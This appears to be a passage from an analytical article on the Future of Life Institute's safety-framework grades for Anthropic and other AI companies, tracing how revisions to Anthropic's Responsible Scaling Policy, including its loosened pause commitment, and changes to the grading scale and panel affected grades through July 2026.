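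The change mattered that May, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* contrasted this with the company's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Anthropic now had thresholds for ASL-4 and said it had ruled out that the model needed ASL-4 safeguards, but it had still not said what those safeguards would be. The episode also showed that Anthropic could withdraw a promise shortly before it fell due, with its board's approval but without needing agreement from anyone outside the company.

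Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May, eight days before Claude Opus 4 launched, and narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it had to guard against. It now excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" ones, which it defined as people who had access, or could request temporary access, to systems that process model weights.

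Anthropic argued that amateurs were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model than by stealing one, and that only a few employees might be capable of theft. The argument is reasonable for weapons, but outsiders cannot easily assess it because Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic relaxed the standard just before first having to meet it, and outsiders could not tell whether its security would have met the old one.

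Anthropic's conduct gave reviewers a better reason for confidence than its revisions to the policy did. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it was sure the model needed them. It had not yet used ASL-3 in December 2024. Reviewers may have counted the early activation in Anthropic's favour, although FLI had limited the evidence in this domain to the frameworks.

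Changes in how FLI produced the grade probably explain more of the rise than changes in the policy. Scores rose for every company that already had a framework, by 0.48 for Anthropic, 0.70 for Google DeepMind and 1.10 for OpenAI. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made more changes that could justify higher scores, since both had published new versions of their frameworks and OpenAI's was no longer a beta. SaferAI's ratings may also have helped OpenAI, because reviewers who saw it rated only two points apart from Anthropic would have had less reason to give the two very different grades.

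The change of panel could in theory explain Anthropic's whole rise. If every member graded this domain in both years, the two who left had each given Anthropic a D, and the newcomer gave it a B+, the average would have risen from 1.67 to 2.17 with no other grade changing. But a B+ seems unlikely, given how little confidence the panel had in any framework.

The most plausible explanation is that a C no longer required outside oversight, since reviewers complained about weak oversight and vague pauses in both years. Zhipu AI's score shows that the wording of the scale could matter. The company had no framework in either year, but its score fell from 0.35 to 0 after FLI stopped allowing a D for companies that had only promised a framework. SaferAI, which did not use FLI's scale, rated Anthropic lower in 2025 than in October 2024, though changes in SaferAI's method may partly explain this.

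## Later grades, after Anthropic loosened its pause commitment

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose to C+ in December 2025 and to B- in July 2026. Between those editions, in February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to halt training if it could not be sure in advance of having adequate safeguards. These are FLI's grades for the domain since July 2025:

| | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
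|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.15) | C+ (2.65) | B- |
| OpenAI | C (2.0) | C+ (2.55) | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.5) | C+ (2.45) | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.5) | D+ (1.62) | C- |
| xAI | D+ (1.5) | D+ (1.50) | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0) | D- (0.88) | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | not graded | F (0.55) | D- |
| DeepSeek | F (0) | F (0.55) | F |
| Mistral | not graded | not graded | F |

In July 2026 FLI gave only letters for individual domains, so a B- could mean anything from 2.7 to just under 3.0.

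### December 2025: a higher grade for the same policy

In December, reviewers graded version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the same text the panel had graded in July. Anthropic's score still rose by 0.50, and OpenAI's rose by 0.55, also without a new framework. Changes in how FLI and its reviewers produced the grades probably explain most of both increases.

FLI had rewritten the grading scale again. The new scale, in the Future of Life Institute's December report, was less about confidence that a framework would prevent a catastrophe than about how complete and clear it was:

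| Grade | Framework |
|---|---|
| A | Comprehensive, with clear thresholds, safeguards and governance, and strong accountability |
| B | Robust, with defined thresholds and oversight, and only minor gaps |
| C | Basic, without clear thresholds or detailed governance |
| D | Weak, with vague safeguards and poorly defined accountability |
| F | No credible framework |

This standard suits Anthropic, whose policy is long and detailed. A reviewer who doubts that a policy would prevent a catastrophe can still agree that it has defined thresholds and oversight.

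Two reviewers had also joined the panel's six existing members. Sharon Li studies reliable machine learning at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Yi Zeng heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. FLI still arranged the evidence under SaferAI's headings but left all the scoring to its own reviewers.

Google DeepMind, which had published a new framework in September, gained 0.95, nearly twice as much as Anthropic. Reviewers praised the framework for adding manipulation and misalignment to the risks it covers, and for tests that give warning before a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic now led Google DeepMind by 0.20 and OpenAI by 0.10.

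The Future of Life Institute wrote that, among the American and British companies, only Anthropic had explicit transparency commitments and provisions for independent audits. This slightly overstated Anthropic's lead, because FLI's own grading sheet lists independent security audits in OpenAI's framework. Reviewers repeated earlier complaints about vague thresholds and weak independent oversight, and said companies often described safeguards only in general terms. FLI advised Anthropic to adopt measurable thresholds tied to risk and to provide better evidence that its safeguards work.

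In the existential safety domain, one reviewer objected that some of Anthropic's safeguards would apply only once a model could automate the work of junior researchers. That could be too late if testers can't reliably find out what a model can do.

FLI's summary of the comments on frameworks faulted Meta for not defining how it would halt development but didn't mention Anthropic's pause commitment. The commitment may therefore have added little to Anthropic's grade even before Anthropic weakened it.

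### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

In the 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever it could build more capable models before it could meet their safety requirements. In version 3.0, it promised only to delay development and release as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The Future of Life Institute included both wordings in its evidence for the July 2026 panel.

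Anthropic's commitment to pause used to depend mainly on whether its own safeguards were ready. It now also depends on competitors, and Anthropic has not promised to stop if it is level with them or behind. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a significant lead, and outsiders have no agreed way to measure one. FLI thought Anthropic had the strongest model at the time of the July edition, so Anthropic may well have met the condition then, but a competitor's next release could change that.

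Anthropic argued that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, and that adopting strong safeguards regardless of what competitors did could be counterproductive. This argument has some merit, because if Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not, the public would still be exposed to dangerous models, and a less careful company might take the lead. Anthropic had made a similar argument earlier, in the footnote that let it lower its safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection. In version 3.0, it made this exception a central part of the policy.

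Anthropic also separated its own plans from its more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a strong case that using or stealing their models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself commits to less than this and hopes to promote the rest through example, research and advocacy. It also turned some of its firm commitments into public goals, which it sets out in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap.

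The July 2026 panel graded version 3.2, dated 29 April 2026. It differs from the version graded in December in several ways:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.2 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Required if safeguards are not ready | Promised only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead |
| Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Informed of decisions | Must approve if a comparison with competitors plays a major role |
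| Models that could help state weapons programmes | ASL-4 expected, but not defined | Measures at least as strong as ASL-3, for a wider set of uses |
| Highest threshold for automated AI research | At least ASL-4 security | Five practices, such as exploring new security methods and monitoring internal development |
| Public reporting | Summaries when releasing a model | Risk reports every three to six months |
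| Outside review | Yearly, of procedure only | The same, plus a review of substance for some risk reports |

Some of these changes strengthen the policy. The board and the trust can now block a decision when Anthropic justifies a risk mainly by citing its competitors, which is when outsiders have most reason to be suspicious. But Anthropic decides whether the comparison played a "major role", which weakens this check. For other decisions, FLI found it unclear whether either body had a veto.

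The new outside review also goes further than the yearly one, because the reviewer assesses Anthropic's analysis and can recommend ways to reduce the risk. Anthropic has to commission it only if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic could avoid the review by publishing nearly everything, but outsiders could then check the analysis themselves.

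Anthropic has continued to revise the policy. Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and appears to still be in force in December 2026.

### The objections

A promise to pause is most valuable when competitors are not pausing, because that is when a company is under the most pressure to continue. If every company makes an exception for what its competitors do, each can use the others as a reason not to stop. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) warned that this encourages "a collective race to the bottom", and its panel wanted pausing to be a unilateral red line. FLI's first recommendation to Anthropic was to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments.

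Stuart Russell, who has been on every panel, said in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that companies had backed away from requiring safety measures to match a system's capabilities before release. He said they now planned to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That overstates Anthropic's policy, which still requires safeguards and a published analysis of the remaining risk. But Anthropic can now justify going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the risk from its competitors' models.

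In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. According to the Future of Life Institute, their proposals would apply only if several well-resourced companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on verifiable terms. Neither company offered to go first, and the proposals did not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A coordinated pause would address Anthropic's concern about competitors, but until one exists, the public has only Anthropic's loosened commitment to rely on.

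### July 2026: a B- and a complaint about moving goalposts

In July 2026, Anthropic got an overall grade of C+ (2.66), almost the same as its 2.67 in December. OpenAI got a C (2.28) and Google DeepMind a C (2.01). Anthropic led every domain except risk assessment, where FLI put OpenAI first.

Reviewers judged Anthropic's safety framework the most detailed, citing its definitions, thresholds, risk tiers and analysis of how harm could occur. They also gave Anthropic credit for its Responsible Scaling Officer, yearly check on procedure and outside reviews of risk reports.

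The panel criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or voiding their pledges to pause. The Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and said it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". In the full report, a single reviewer made the second remark, specifically about Anthropic's retreat, so it is unclear how many of the seven panelists felt this strongly.

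The other three companies had loosened their commitments in different ways:

- **OpenAI** once promised to release only models whose risk was medium or lower after safeguards. Since April 2025 it has reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It still promises to halt development at its highest threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards.
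- **Google DeepMind** first wrote that it "would" put development or release on hold in some circumstances, then that its response "may involve" doing so. Its two latest versions have no such commitment.
- **Meta** replaced its framework in April 2026. Reviewers said it had backslid on pausing, but FLI gave few details.

### Why the grade did not fall

FLI did not explain how reviewers weighed the weaker pause commitment against the rest of the framework, so any explanation is partly inference. The most important factor is probably the wording of the scale, which was the same in December 2025 and July 2026 and mentions neither pausing nor how firm a company's promises are. A reviewer could follow the scale faithfully and give Anthropic a B- for a detailed framework with defined thresholds, while regretting that Anthropic had made it easier to continue without pausing.

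The July 2026 indicator sheet on frameworks has entries for decision-making, audits, oversight and transparency, but none specifically for halting development, which SaferAI had rated separately in 2025. FLI instead put the old and new wording of Anthropic's pause commitment on the sheet for existential safety. Reviewers had a good chance of noticing the change, because they received all the sheets and the one on frameworks mentioned the comparison with competitors and the shift to public goals. Anthropic's grade for existential safety also rose, from D to D+.

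Anthropic and the three other companies that the panel criticised all got a higher grade for frameworks in the first edition to cover their weaker wording. FLI had also changed the scale in the cases of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but not in those of Anthropic and Meta. The new frameworks were usually fuller in other respects, so the higher grades don't mean that reviewers rewarded companies for dropping pledges. They do suggest that the added detail raised grades by more than the dropped pledges lowered them.

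This time, reviewers also considered Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, dated March 2026, which has thresholds for cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Responsible Scaling Policy still has no thresholds for either, and in July 2025 reviewers had complained most about the policy's narrow range of risks. The B- therefore covers both documents, and the framework may have made up for losses in the policy.

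Some of this improvement probably came from regulation. The compliance framework covers risks such as incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, figures that also appear in California's AI safety law, SB 53, which requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. Anthropic appears to have written the compliance framework to meet its legal duties, but its promise about pausing is in the Responsible Scaling Policy. The pause may therefore not be among the commitments with the clearest legal backing.

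An error in the evidence may also have helped Anthropic's grade. The Future of Life Institute told reviewers that Anthropic's yearly third-party review was "a positive change from previous commitments". But Anthropic had promised the same review, also limited to procedure, since October 2024, and FLI had listed it in its December 2025 evidence.

The rise may also have been very small. Anthropic was 0.05 short of a B- in December, so one reviewer grading it a single step higher could have closed the gap. Two of the December reviewers, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, had left by July, and Robert Trager, who directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had joined. The reviewer who criticised Anthropic's retreat may also have marked it down sharply while others marked it up.

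FLI stopped collecting evidence for the July edition, its fourth, on 3 June 2026, so the panel did not grade version 3.4. FLI describes the index as biannual, so the grade in the next winter edition should take version 3.4 into account.
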